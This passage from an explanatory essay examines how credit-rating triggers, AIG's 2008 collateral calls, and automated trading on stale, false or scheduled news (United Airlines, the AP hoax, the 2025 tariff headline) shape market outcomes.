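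These arguments are stronger for interest step-ups than for early repayment. A higher interest rate compensates the lender for extra risk and usually lets the company keep operating. A repayment clause protects a lender only if the company has the cash, and a company that has just lost its investment-grade rating may not have enough to repay all its lenders. IJGlobal's *Credit crisis* notes that triggers have often protected creditors as intended. But Pamela Stumpp of Moody's, quoted in CFO, described the result of the harshest clauses as "mutual assured destruction" for borrower and creditor.

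### Agencies that avoid costly downgrades

Rating agencies seem to take the effects of their ratings into account, though not in the way Manso recommends. Herpfer and Maturana studied loans whose interest rates depend only on credit ratings, a market of about $900 billion. They measured how much each borrower's interest rate would rise after a downgrade. Many contracts raise the rate only once every two or more notches, so the cost of the next downgrade changes during the life of a loan. This let them compare the same loan at different times, which avoids much of the bias that could arise if stronger companies choose different contracts.

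When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, or 26% below the average. When rating agencies did make costly downgrades, they took longer to do so. They were more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, especially if the client was potentially more profitable.

The agencies appear to have protected their clients by giving less accurate ratings. If an agency held back because a downgrade would push the company towards default, the higher rating could be accurate, but that is unlikely to explain much here. The median downgrade in the sample cost the borrower about $520,000 a year, which is small for companies that borrow on this scale. Herpfer and Maturana also found that, among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default on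 a standard measure based on their assets and debts.

Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, found a similar pattern in the adjustments Moody's makes to companies' accounts. The adjustments were more favourable for borrowers whose loan rates depended on ratings, including when those borrowers suffered economic shocks. Borrowers may also try to influence the ratings. A study publicised by the American Accounting Association found more signs of financial manipulation among companies with rating-based loans than among those whose loans used accounting measures. Herpfer and Maturana doubt that hidden bad news explains their results, since agencies were just as accommodating after a very public collapse in commodity prices.

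These studies measure how a trigger affects the rating, not how much a triggered clause adds to the risk of default. Lending banks seem to take inflated ratings into account. Their spread over the benchmark rate was 6% higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also quicker to sell such loans to other investors, who demanded less extra interest for inflated ratings than the banks did.

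## AIG in 2008: how automatic the collateral calls were

The near-failure of American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, is a famous case of a downgrade that set off collateral calls. In the usual account, given in a ProPublica timeline, the mortgage securities that AIG had insured lost value, rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and demands for collateral nearly bankrupted it. On 16 September the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

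AIG's Financial Products unit had sold *credit default swaps*, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the bond defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that the unit's swaps covered $527 billion of debt at the end of 2007. The damage came from swaps on $78 billion of that debt, which was in *multi-sector CDOs* (collateralized debt obligations), securities that pool mortgage bonds and other debts and divide them into layers. AIG insured the top layers, which lose money only after the layers below have absorbed all the losses they can. Executives at the unit compared the swaps to catastrophe insurance "for stuff that would never happen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*.

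### What could raise a call

Most of the contracts let the banks that bought the swaps, AIG's *counterparties*, demand collateral before any default. A fall in the value of the insured securities was enough by itself once it passed a set percentage. In some contracts, a downgrade of the securities also increased the amount the banks could demand, because it reduced the loss that AIG could leave unsecured. A downgrade of AIG often had the same effect.

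McDonald and Paulson give AIG's collateral terms with three banks in December 2007. Goldman Sachs required no collateral for losses of up to 4% of $17.1 billion in swaps, or about $680 million, as long as AIG's own rating stayed in the AA range. Merrill Lynch allowed 8% of $9.9 billion, or about $790 million, but less if the rating of either AIG or the insured securities fell. The Royal Bank of Scotland required collateral for any fall in value, so a downgrade of AIG couldn't increase the amount due.

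The value of the securities was much easier to dispute than a rating, because the securities rarely traded and each side had to estimate their price.

### The dispute with Goldman Sachs

In March 2005, AIG's chief executive resigned over questionable accounting, and the rating agencies took away the company's AAA rating. The Los Angeles Times reports that the downgrades obliged AIG to post $1.16 billion in collateral. Despite this early warning, AIG sold more than half of its multi-sector swaps after losing the AAA rating.

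Large calls began in 2007 as the housing market fell. According to Truthout's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Goldman demanded $1.8 billion on 27 July, when there were few trades to show what the securities were worth. ProPublica and the Los Angeles Times describe a demand for $1.5 billion in August. AIG disputed the amount and paid $450 million. In October Goldman asked for another $3 billion and got $1.5 billion. The two companies were still arguing in January 2008, when 21 of their executives held a conference call. By then AIG had paid about $2 billion and wanted some of it back, according to a New York Times report quoted in Truthdig's *Goldman’s Hand in AIG’s Collapse*.

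Goldman later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, that its prices reflected worsening market conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs execs defend pursuit of payments from AIG* (2010) reports that critics thought Goldman's aggressive demands had added to AIG's problems. The critics had some reason for suspicion, because Goldman both estimated the fall in value and collected the money, whereas a rating agency doesn't receive the collateral that its downgrade triggers. On the day of its first call, Goldman also bought swaps that would pay $100 million if AIG went bankrupt.

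None of this shows that Goldman's estimates were too low. Prices kept falling, and other banks made large calls too. AIG and Goldman never fully agreed on the size of the losses. By November 2008, AIG had paid Goldman $8.4 billion on one group of swaps, based on AIG's own calculation of the loss in value. Goldman put the loss at $9.6 billion. It told SIGTARP, the official watchdog for the American bank bailout, that it had bought enough protection from other firms to cover the difference.

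The total collateral AIG had posted rose from $5.3 billion, as disclosed in February 2008, to $9.7 billion in May and $16.5 billion by 31 July. AIG's own rating stayed in the AA range throughout, so it probably posted most of this collateral because the securities had lost value or their ratings had fallen. Because of its 2005 downgrades, AIG still had to post more than it would have with an AAA rating.

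### What a downgrade would permit

On 6 August 2008, AIG's *Form 10-Q* (2008), a quarterly report to the American securities regulator, estimated what further downgrades could cost the company under its contracts as of 31 July. At that time, Moody's rated AIG's long-term debt Aa3 and S&P rated it AA-, both with a negative outlook.

| Rating falls to | Extra collateral if both agencies downgrade | Extra collateral if only one does | Payments if both downgrade and contracts end early |
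|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A+ (one notch) | $13.3 billion | $10.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| A2 or A (second notch) | $1.2 billion more | $1.1 billion more | $0.8 billion more |
| Both notches | $14.5 billion | $11.6 billion | $5.4 billion |

The first two steps add up to the widely quoted $14.5 billion. The first notch accounted for more than nine-tenths of that, and a one-notch downgrade by a single agency would have been enough to trigger $10.5 billion in calls. Many of the companies in Moody's 2002 survey had not disclosed their triggers, but the agencies that rated AIG could read these figures nearly six weeks before they downgraded it.

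AIG had written only that downgrades "would permit counterparties to make additional calls" for up to $14.5 billion. It based this estimate on July prices and included the swaps on CDOs, other derivatives, and investment contracts with municipalities. The press often reported the $14.5 billion as money AIG had to raise. ProPublica, for example, wrote in its timeline that AIG was "forced to raise" it on 15 September.

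The downgrades went further than the filing's two steps. ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) records that Moody's cut its rating of AIG's debt by two notches to A2. S&P cut its counterparty rating, which concerns AIG's ability to honour its contracts, by three notches to A-. AIG had given no figure for ratings below A, warning only that it might owe "substantial additional collateral".

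That evening it wasn't clear whether the swap clauses had taken effect. *AIG Downgrades of Monday Do Not Trigger Collateral Posting for Swaps*, a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, relied on an early New York Times story, which reported that the swap contracts referred to ratings of AIG's long-term senior debt and that these hadn't yet changed. A reader then pasted in a corrected version of the story, which reported that Moody's had cut the debt rating and that AIG might have to post up to $10.5 billion. The filing gave the same figure for a one-notch downgrade by one agency.

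McDonald and Paulson provide better evidence of what the banks demanded. Total calls on the multi-sector swaps rose by $8.6 billion between Friday 12 September and Monday 15 September, and the French bank Société Générale accounted for more than half the increase. McDonald and Paulson attribute the rise to the downgrades, although the investment bank Lehman Brothers also collapsed that weekend and falling prices may have contributed. Life Insurance International's *Countering criticism of the Federal* gives a much higher figure for the extra demands, $20 billion.

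Many of AIG's swaps did not require it to post new collateral. The RBS contracts already required full collateral, and some others had no collateral clause. The largest group covered $379 billion of corporate loans and prime mortgages, and had mainly helped European banks reduce the capital that regulators required them to hold. McDonald and Paulson know of no collateral calls on these swaps.

### Where people still had a choice

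The rating agencies chose when to downgrade AIG and by how much. S&P had expected to cut the rating by one notch if AIG's earnings didn't stabilise by the third quarter, according to Claims Journal's *S&P Sees No Affect on AIG’s Ratings from Q2 Loss* (2008). On 12 September both S&P and Moody's warned of possible downgrades, and three days later S&P cut the rating by three notches. One of its reasons was AIG's "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs". A staff report by the House Oversight Committee (2012) likewise attributes the downgrades to rising collateral calls and then describes how the downgrades triggered more calls, a circular problem that had troubled the agencies after Enron.

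Once the ratings fell, each bank had to decide whether to demand the additional collateral its contract now allowed. The Wall Street Journal suggested that night that Wall Street banks might hold back for fear of starting a wider panic, while banks in Europe and Asia had less reason to. But if AIG went bankrupt, a bank could keep any collateral it already held and would have to claim the rest alongside the other creditors. That gave each bank a reason to demand collateral quickly, whatever it thought of the downgrade.

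AIG also had some room to resist. In 2007 it met less than half of Goldman's first two demands. On 15 September 2008, banks had called for $12.4 billion more collateral than AIG had posted. Some of that gap reflected disagreements about value, but by then AIG was also short of cash.

The right to end contracts early seemed less likely to matter, because AIG thought some counterparties wouldn't want to give up a valuable contract. The collateral calls were predictable in direction and partly in size, but they weren't automatic in the way Disney's interest step-up was.

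### The cash that AIG lost elsewhere

AIG made its other large bet on housing through securities lending rather than swaps. Its life insurance companies lent bonds to banks and brokers, who handed over cash as security, and AIG invested the cash. Either side could usually end a loan with a day's notice, which is why lenders normally keep such cash in safe investments they can sell quickly. By the end of 2007, AIG had put 65% of the cash into mortgage-backed securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs, compared with an average of 33% in an industry survey.

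By 30 June 2008 AIG owed these borrowers $75.1 billion, while the investments it had made with their cash were worth $59.5 billion. If all the borrowers had returned their bonds, AIG would have had to find $15.5 billion elsewhere. It eventually lost at least $21 billion on this business, compared with more than $33.9 billion on the multi-sector swaps by 16 September.

The borrowers began to leave before the downgrades, although no clause required them to. McDonald and Paulson think that AIG's announcement of large losses on 6 August, and the possibility that these would lead to a downgrade, made them leave sooner. AIG paid them $5.2 billion on 15 September alone, and they asked for $24 billion between 12 and 30 September. AIG was also unable to renew its *commercial paper*, the short-term debt that companies routinely replace as it falls due.

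On the same day, banks used their contractual rights to demand another $8.6 billion from AIG on the swaps, and borrowers who were free to stay withdrew $5.2 billion. The borrowers withdrew the money partly because they expected a downgrade, but they had made that forecast themselves before any agency published it.

The size of the rescue also suggests that the rating clauses were only part of the problem. Over the weekend before the downgrades, Goldman and JP Morgan tried to arrange a $75 billion loan for AIG, about five times the $14.5 billion in the filing. A lender would want some margin for error, but hardly that much if the downgrade were the only threat. Within two weeks of receiving the Federal Reserve's money, AIG had put more than $13 billion of it into its life insurance companies.

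### What would have happened without the clauses

The strongest evidence for blaming the downgrade comes from Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance regulator, who spent that weekend looking for cash in AIG's accounts. He told the Los Angeles Times that AIG couldn't have met the calls after a downgrade of even one notch. This shows that the clauses were enough to exhaust AIG's cash by mid-September, though AIG might have failed even without them.

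If the swap contracts had ignored AIG's own rating but had otherwise been the same, the unmet calls would have been about $3.8 billion, which is the $12.4 billion total minus the $8.6 billion increase. AIG would still have needed that money and $5.2 billion for the securities borrowers, with more withdrawals likely. At the end of June, the parent company had $9.2 billion in unused credit lines, but $5.3 billion of that was from its own subsidiaries. AIG might have gained days or weeks, perhaps long enough to sell some businesses. A downgrade could still have frightened off the borrowers, even without a rating clause.

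Removing every collateral clause would have made a much bigger difference. AIG would have kept the $22.4 billion it had posted by 16 September, slightly more than it eventually lost on securities lending. It would have owed money on the swaps only when the insured securities defaulted. But the banks might not have bought the swaps on those terms, or might have paid less for them. As McDonald and Paulson point out, any loss that AIG left unsecured was in effect a loan from the bank to AIG.

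Stricter contracts could also have prevented the jump. If every bank had demanded full collateral from the start, as RBS did, AIG would have gradually paid out more in 2007 and early 2008. A downgrade would then have triggered no extra calls on these swaps. AIG might still have run out of cash, but its executives would have had more warning.

AIG's survival makes it impossible to check whether the downgrades were self-fulfilling. They increased the risk of default by triggering collateral calls, but they also helped persuade the government to make the loan that prevented a default.

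### Was AIG illiquid or insolvent?

A company is *illiquid* if it can't raise cash quickly without selling assets for less than they are worth, and *insolvent* if its assets are worth less than its debts. If AIG was only illiquid, the clauses nearly destroyed a sound company because prices had fallen temporarily. If it was insolvent, they mainly brought forward a failure that was already likely.

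Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG Financial Products until early 2008, called the insured CDOs "money good", meaning that they would pay in full. In 2010 he told the inquiry commission that he had expected no actual economic losses on the portfolio, according to Insurance Journal's *Financial Crisis Panel Hears from AIG’s Cassano, Goldman’s Lewis* (2010). AIG's stress tests were less optimistic, putting possible losses from defaults at $5.0 billion or $8.5 billion in June 2008, but AIG had by then recorded $26.1 billion in losses based on market values. AIG had explained a similar gap in March by saying that prices included extra discounts because the securities were hard to sell.

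Scott Polakoff, a federal regulator, similarly told Congress in March 2009 that the CDOs had produced no realised credit losses and that the risk lay in the collateral calls, according to the notes in Emptywheel's *Financial Services AIG Hearing Liveblog Panel 1* (2009). The lack of realised losses was weak evidence that the CDOs were safe, because the lower layers absorb losses first and defaults may take years to reach the top.

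McDonald and Paulson tested Cassano's claim by following the securities until September 2014. The New York Fed had bought the insured CDOs and the remaining securities-lending investments through two special companies. By then, write-downs had reached 1.3% on the CDOs and 8.3% on the lending investments. The CDO figure is probably too low, because losses on many of the CDOs appear only once they are paid off. Among those already paid off, write-downs averaged 5.6%. A broader study by Cordell, Huang and Williams found average write-downs of 26% on the top layers of CDOs issued in 2004 and 44% on those from 2005.

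The New York Fed gained about $9.5 billion in total on the two companies. It sold most of the assets well below face value but had bought them cheaply, paying 58% of face value for one of the CDOs. Prices recovered somewhat, so some of the 2008 losses were temporary, but the losses on the underlying loans still disprove Cassano's claim that the securities would pay in full.

Experts also disagree about whether the life insurance companies were solvent. McDonald and Paulson calculated that several of the largest would have appeared insolvent without the money they received after the rescue. Dinallo testified that together they would have been solvent by about $10 billion without federal help. McDonald and Paulson conclude that AIG had problems with both liquidity and solvency, but they didn't try to assess whether the whole company was insolvent. Prices in September 2008 reflected all the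 outcomes investors feared, whereas the later write-downs reflect only the outcome that occurred, which included a large government rescue.

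## Trading programs that read stale and fabricated news

Researchers know what AIG's contracts allowed, though they still argue about what people chose to do under them. Trading firms, by contrast, keep their programs' response rules secret. Anyone can buy second-by-second records of share prices, but they don't show whether a person or a program sent an order. False news stories help a little because they separate the effect of publication from the effect of a real event.

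### From headline to order

Many trading firms pay companies such as RavenPack to turn news into numbers. RavenPack's software scores every article on the Dow Jones Newswire. *First to “Read” the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) explains that the software first identifies the companies an article mentions and, where it can, the type of event, such as a completed acquisition. It then gives each company a relevance score from 0 to 100 and a sentiment score from 0 (bad news) to 100 (good news). A company that announces a takeover gets a relevance score of 100, while the bank that advised on it gets about 20. Subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears.

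The subscriber's own program then trades according to a rule. For example (the numbers are invented), a hedge fund might program its computers to sell $2 million of a company's shares whenever an article scores at least 90 for relevance and under 40 for sentiment. The rule is a trigger, like the collateral clauses. RavenPack advised its customers to ignore articles with relevance scores below 90, and von Beschwitz and colleagues found that prices barely reacted to those articles.

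There are several ways to score the text. Fortune (2013) describes feeds from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag individual words, rank each as good or bad, and add up the ranks. A cruder program looks for combinations of keywords from an approved source. A language model can use the whole sentence, but it can't determine from the sentence alone whether the event happened.

Careful firms therefore add checks before their programs send an order. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) lists some that firms applied to tweets, including whether other verified sources had confirmed the news, where the tweet came from, whether similar tweets were appearing and whether the wider market was moving. A program can also check whether a story is new. But waiting for confirmation takes time, and a firm that trades on news usually tries to be first.

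### United Airlines, September 2008

In December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008, the article appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*, with no date linking it to 2002. A Google News program found and indexed it. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company came across it while searching the internet for recent bankruptcies, and sent a summary and a link to Bloomberg's service for financial professionals.

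In *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstructed what happened next from press reports and price data.

| Time on 8 September | Event | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
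| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes its first correction | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The stock fell as much as 76% from the previous day's close of $12.30 and ended the day down 11.2%. At the low, the company had lost roughly $1.2 billion of its market value of about $1.6 billion.

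The Google program clearly acted automatically, but the story reached Bloomberg only because a person passed it on. That person missed a clue in the article, which gave United's share price as 97 cents when it was about $12.

The evidence that programs did the selling is weaker. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li (2010), which found that investors heavily used *intermarket sweep orders*, a way of trading immediately on several exchanges at once. Trades became more frequent and spread across more exchanges, but they didn't become larger. Programs often trade this way, but people can send such orders too. The price also began to fall four minutes after the summary appeared, so people had plenty of time to read it.

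The share price had recovered more than half of its fall by the time Nasdaq halted trading, nine minutes before Bloomberg reported the denial. Some buyers may have discovered that the story was old, and others may have thought $3 was too cheap. It is impossible to tell from the prices why they bought, or whether they were people or programs.

A program that checked only whether the same story had run in the past week or month would have accepted a six-year-old article as new.

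### Estimating the price without the false story

United's share price would have moved that week even if the article had never resurfaced. To estimate how, Carvalho and colleagues first measured how United's shares normally moved with the stock market, other airlines and the price of oil:

United's return = *c* + β₁ × market return + β₂ × airline return + β₃ × oil return + *e*

Each return is the percentage change in price minus what a risk-free investment would have earned. The term *c* is a constant, and *e* covers everything specific to United. The coefficients come from 15-minute price changes between 3 March and 5 September 2008. As expected, United's shares tended to rise with the market and with other airlines, and to fall when oil became more expensive. The three factors explained about 40% of the variation in United's returns.

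They then kept the coefficients fixed, put in the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil from 8 September onwards, and set *e* to zero to predict the return for each 15-minute interval. They added these predicted returns to the last price before the false story to estimate the path the share price would have taken without it.

The estimate becomes less certain with time because errors accumulate. The typical error was about 1.3% over one 15-minute interval, and it grows with the square root of the number of intervals. After three trading days, or 78 intervals, a price would have to be about a fifth below the estimate to fall outside two standard errors.

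United's price was still that far below the estimate at the end of the third day. For the rest of the week after 8 September, it averaged 19% below the estimate. It came close only on the seventh trading day, 16 September, when the average gap was 1.6%, and it stayed close for over a week.

In the model, the effect of any other news about United that week counts as an effect of the false story. Lehman Brothers was about to collapse, and both it and United had important dealings with JP Morgan Chase, but adding a measure of the health of American banks barely changed the results. Shares in four other large American airlines followed a similar pattern, falling 26% to 32% at their lowest points and taking days to recover, so an unrelated problem at United is an unlikely explanation.

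Carvalho and colleagues also tested whether the recovery was slow because the shares had become harder to trade or because investors had become wary of uncertain news about United. Neither explanation fitted the data well, and the researchers left the slow recovery unexplained. Slow access to the correction wasn't the cause, because Bloomberg had published it before trading resumed.

United did not go bankrupt after the false report, and its parent company merged with Continental Airlines in 2010. In a later article, *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?* (2011), Carvalho, Klagge and Moench suggested that a week is a long time for share prices to be wrong but probably too short to affect companies' investment decisions.

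### The Associated Press hoax, April 2013

At 1:07:50 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. Users retweeted the message 4,000 times in less than five minutes, according to R&D World. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 145 points, or 1%. The TRADE's *Don't make a hash of it!* reports that the index was back to its earlier level about four minutes later.

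Estimates of the temporary loss vary. WatersTechnology's *Post ‘Hash Crash,’ Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* puts it at $121 billion for companies in the S&P 500 index, while *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) gives more than $136 billion. Scientific American reports losses of $200 billion at one point.

The press quickly blamed trading programs. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Rogow reported as fact that a program searching for words such as "explosion" and "White House" had started the selling. Programmers told him that a small firm could have done it if its orders were large enough to set off other programs that sell when prices fall. But he also reported that regulators had not identified the firm or firms involved by 6 May, so his claim about the program seems to rest on what experts thought likely.

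Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, thought people had traded first. He told Fortune that the first high-speed trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most programs respond within milliseconds. Most also respond only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. In his view, programs that follow the market joined in once the selling had begun.

The 15-second delay could fit either a person or a program. A person could read a dozen words and press a button in that time, but a program might also take that long if it required several retweets or a first fall in prices before trading. Rogow and Hunsader do agree that price-following programs, which didn't need to read the tweet, probably made the fall worse.

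Rogow reports that some news-reading programs stayed out of the crash because their checks found no confirmation of the tweet and automatically stopped them from trading. People also had reasons to doubt the tweet. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* points out that it capitalised "Explosions" and used the president's first name, both unusual for AP, and that no independent source had confirmed it.

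### The tariff headline, April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced tariffs on America's trading partners, and share prices fell for several days. At about 8:30 am on 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, whether the government would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett said the president would decide. Later that morning, a headline spread claiming Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.

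Most of the times below come from Czopek's *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (2025), and the Reuters time is from WTTW News' *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025).

| Time on 7 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices begin to climb |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an account on X with about 700 followers, makes the first known post |
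| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on the business channel CNBC repeat it |
| 10:19 | Reuters, a news agency, repeats it and cites CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports a White House denial |

The value of the stock market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Michigan Public (2025), which cites Dow Jones Market Data. By 10:41, the S&P 500 had lost about $2.5 trillion, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

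Prices began to rise about two minutes before the first known post, so that post can't have started the rally. Hammer Capital said trading desks had been sending out the headline since 10:09. The person behind Walter Bloomberg also claimed to have seen it then, but nobody has established where it came from. The headline may have spread first through private messages, or prices may have started rising for another reason and traders then used the headline to explain the rise.

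The price rise also helped to spread the headline. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account couldn't find the story on the main news agencies' feeds, but found another account's post from 10:12 and decided that the story must be credible "given the market movement". Euronews (2025) reports that a CNBC presenter then said on air, "I think we can go with this headline". Reuters relied on CNBC. If the headline had caused the rise, using the rise to confirm it was circular. A program that checks market movements before acting on a tweet could make the same mistake.

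Every step known to have spread this story involved people. Programs must have made many of the trades, since high-speed trading accounted for nearly half of trading volume by 2015, according to a study that von Beschwitz and colleagues cite. But no published evidence shows which programs, if any, responded to the headline rather than to rising prices.

This headline was more like a forecast than the other two stories, because it concerned a decision that Trump had not yet announced. Two days later, he announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for every country except China. Officials may have learned from the rally how much investors wanted a pause, but Czopek gives no evidence that it influenced the decision. The idea was already under discussion, as the question to Hassett shows.

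### Using a news feed's mistakes as an experiment

These three cases can't separate the effect of machine reading from the effect of people reading the same words. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found a way to separate them using ordinary news. RavenPack had improved its software over several years and ran each version on articles going back to February 2004. The researchers used the 2012 version as their best guide to which articles mattered to a company, and the older versions to see what scores traders had received at the time.

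The study covered articles published between April 2009, when the high-speed feed began, and September 2012. In 314,570 cases, both versions of RavenPack rated an article highly relevant to a company. In another 7,342, the old version missed an article that the new one rated highly relevant. People reading the newswire could see both kinds of article, so if prices reacted faster to the ones RavenPack had flagged, the likely reason was that programs were acting on its scores.

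They measured how much of the price movement happened almost at once:

speed = movement in the first 5 seconds ÷ (movement in the first 5 seconds + movement from 6 to 120 seconds)

Price rises and falls both count as positive. The researchers chose five seconds because a program can easily trade in that time, but a person can't read an article and act on it.

On average, 13.2% of the movement came in the first five seconds. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher, or about 10% in relative terms, for articles that RavenPack had correctly flagged than for those it had missed. For the correctly flagged articles, trading volume also came sooner and prices moved more strongly in the direction of RavenPack's sentiment score.

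Before April 2009, when traders weren't yet receiving the scores, the researchers found no significant difference in how quickly prices reacted to missed articles and to others, based on 482,164 cases. If the missed articles had simply been less important or harder to understand, prices should have reacted more slowly to them in that period too.

They also studied articles that the old software had wrongly rated as highly relevant. At first, prices moved about as much as they did after relevant articles. The movement began to reverse after about 30 seconds and had mostly disappeared after two minutes. In the most detailed analysis, the false rating added about 0.56 *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, to the initial movement, which is about 0.3 cents on a $50 share. The estimated reversal was of similar size but not statistically significant, so the evidence for it comes mainly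 from a graph of average prices.

Traders relied more on the scores in industries where the scores had worked well. When RavenPack had been one standard deviation more informative about an industry over the previous six months, its sentiment scores had a 57% to 100% larger effect on five-second returns. The study's results don't show whether programs had adjusted themselves or people had reprogrammed them. Either way, a news service or forecaster with a better record may get a stronger response to the same words, so a response rule measured in one year may be out of date the next.

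Later versions of the study found the largest effects for company press releases. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018) suggested that press releases were timelier and easier for programs to interpret. Their published paper (2020) emphasises the software's ability to discount companies' positive spin.

### How much machines contribute to swings and corrections

The RavenPack study is much better evidence of automatic trading than the three famous cases, but the effects it found are tiny. United's shares fell by about 76%, more than 10,000 times the average distortion from a wrongly rated article. The study covered only one provider, and the researchers expect the total effect of machine reading to be much larger. Still, an average over ordinary business news can't show what would happen after a false report of a bombing, when many programs might sell at once.

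Programs may also make large price swings worse by discouraging other traders. Von Beschwitz and colleagues found that in the first five seconds after RavenPack flagged an article, trading became more expensive and each dollar traded moved the price more. They argue that traders without the feed are wary of dealing with someone who may already have the news. With fewer willing buyers, a rush to sell on a false report could push the price down further.

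It is less clear whether people or machines correct the mistakes, because the study by von Beschwitz and colleagues doesn't identify who made the correcting trades. They attribute the corrections to people, since 30 seconds is about how long a fast trader would need to read an article. But CAIA's *Inaccurate News Analytics* points out that a better program would also have had time to profit from RavenPack's errors.

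In the larger cases, the speed of recovery depended partly on how quickly someone could disprove the story. AP soon confirmed that its tweet was a hoax, and prices recovered within minutes. The tariff rumour took longer because investors needed an answer from the White House. Faster programs could have reacted sooner once that answer came, but they couldn't have shortened the wait for it. United's shares took a week to recover even though everyone could see the correction, so faster reading wouldn't have been enough there either.

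Firms that trade on a hoax usually lose money when prices recover, so they have a reason to add checks. But checks take time, which loses money when a story is true because faster firms get the better prices. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a program without checks earns an extra $10,000 on each of 200 true stories and loses $500,000 on one hoax. It is still $1.5 million ahead, so its owners might reasonably leave it as it is, even if its trades make the next false report more damaging for everyone else. In 2013, Hunsader predicted that the AP hoax would encourage firms to develop news-reading programs faster and that a future false tweet could do much more harm.

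## Millisecond trading on scheduled economic and central-bank releases

Official statistics are easier to study than hoaxes because everyone knows when they will appear. The US government publishes its monthly count of jobs outside farming, known as *nonfarm payrolls*, at 8:30 am Washington time on a scheduled date. Trading firms have their programs ready, and researchers can measure how prices move from the moment of release. Most of these releases are statistics rather than forecasts, but the programs compare each one with a published forecast before trading.

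### How a release reaches a program

Data companies turn each release into a short coded message, so a program only has to read the number from a known position. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, describe a Thomson Reuters feed that covered more than 1,200 economic indicators in formats designed for trading programs. Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur (2016), in *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements*, report that a rival feed, AlphaFlash, charged roughly $10,000 a month for several major series, including inflation and employment.

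Releases do not always arrive on schedule. *Speed, Algorithmic Trading, and Market Quality around Macroeconomic News Announcements* (Scholtus, van Dijk and Frijns, 2012) compared official release times with the times at which the news reached Thomson Reuters' network. Most releases were punctual, but the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions could arrive minutes before or after the scheduled time. One in June 2011 came almost three minutes early. A trading program therefore has to act when the message arrives rather than at the scheduled time.

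### Trading on the surprise

A payroll figure of 180,000 new jobs is neither good nor bad news by itself, because share prices already reflect what investors expected. The program needs a measure of that expectation, and the usual one is the *consensus forecast*, the median of the estimates that economists give to a company such as Bloomberg. It then calculates the *surprise*:

surprise = (released figure − consensus forecast) ÷ standard deviation of past differences

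Dividing by the standard deviation puts different releases on the same scale, so a program can compare a surprise in jobs with one in house sales.

Suppose a program buys shares if the payroll surprise is above 0.2 and sells if it is below −0.2. The standard deviation of past differences is 75,000 jobs (all these numbers are invented). The same figure of 180,000 can lead to either trade:

| | Consensus of 150,000 | Consensus of 210,000 |
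|---|---|---|
| Difference from consensus | +30,000 | −30,000 |
| Surprise | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| What the program does | Buys | Sells |
| Typical move in share prices | Up 0.12% | Down 0.12% |

The last row uses a real estimate from Chordia and colleagues, who measured prices from five minutes before each release to five minutes after it. They found that a payroll surprise of one standard deviation moved the American stock market by about 30 basis points, or 0.3%. Of the 27 kinds of release they tested, 18 had a statistically significant effect, and payrolls had the largest. Higher inflation or new unemployment claims than expected pushed share prices down, so a program trading on those releases needs the opposite rule. The effect of a surprise also varied with the state of the economy, so a firm has to update its rule over time.

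The consensus is a published forecast that helps determine how the programs trade, but their trades can't make it come true, because the government has already counted the jobs by then. An economist who raised the consensus from 150,000 to 210,000 could turn a rise in share prices into a fall without changing the payroll figure. One economist would struggle to do this alone, since an average of 90 gave estimates for payrolls and a single outlier hardly moves a median. A forecaster whom many of the others followed would have a better chance. If that forecaster also published a forecast of how shares would react, the programs' trades could help make it correct.

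### Responses within five milliseconds

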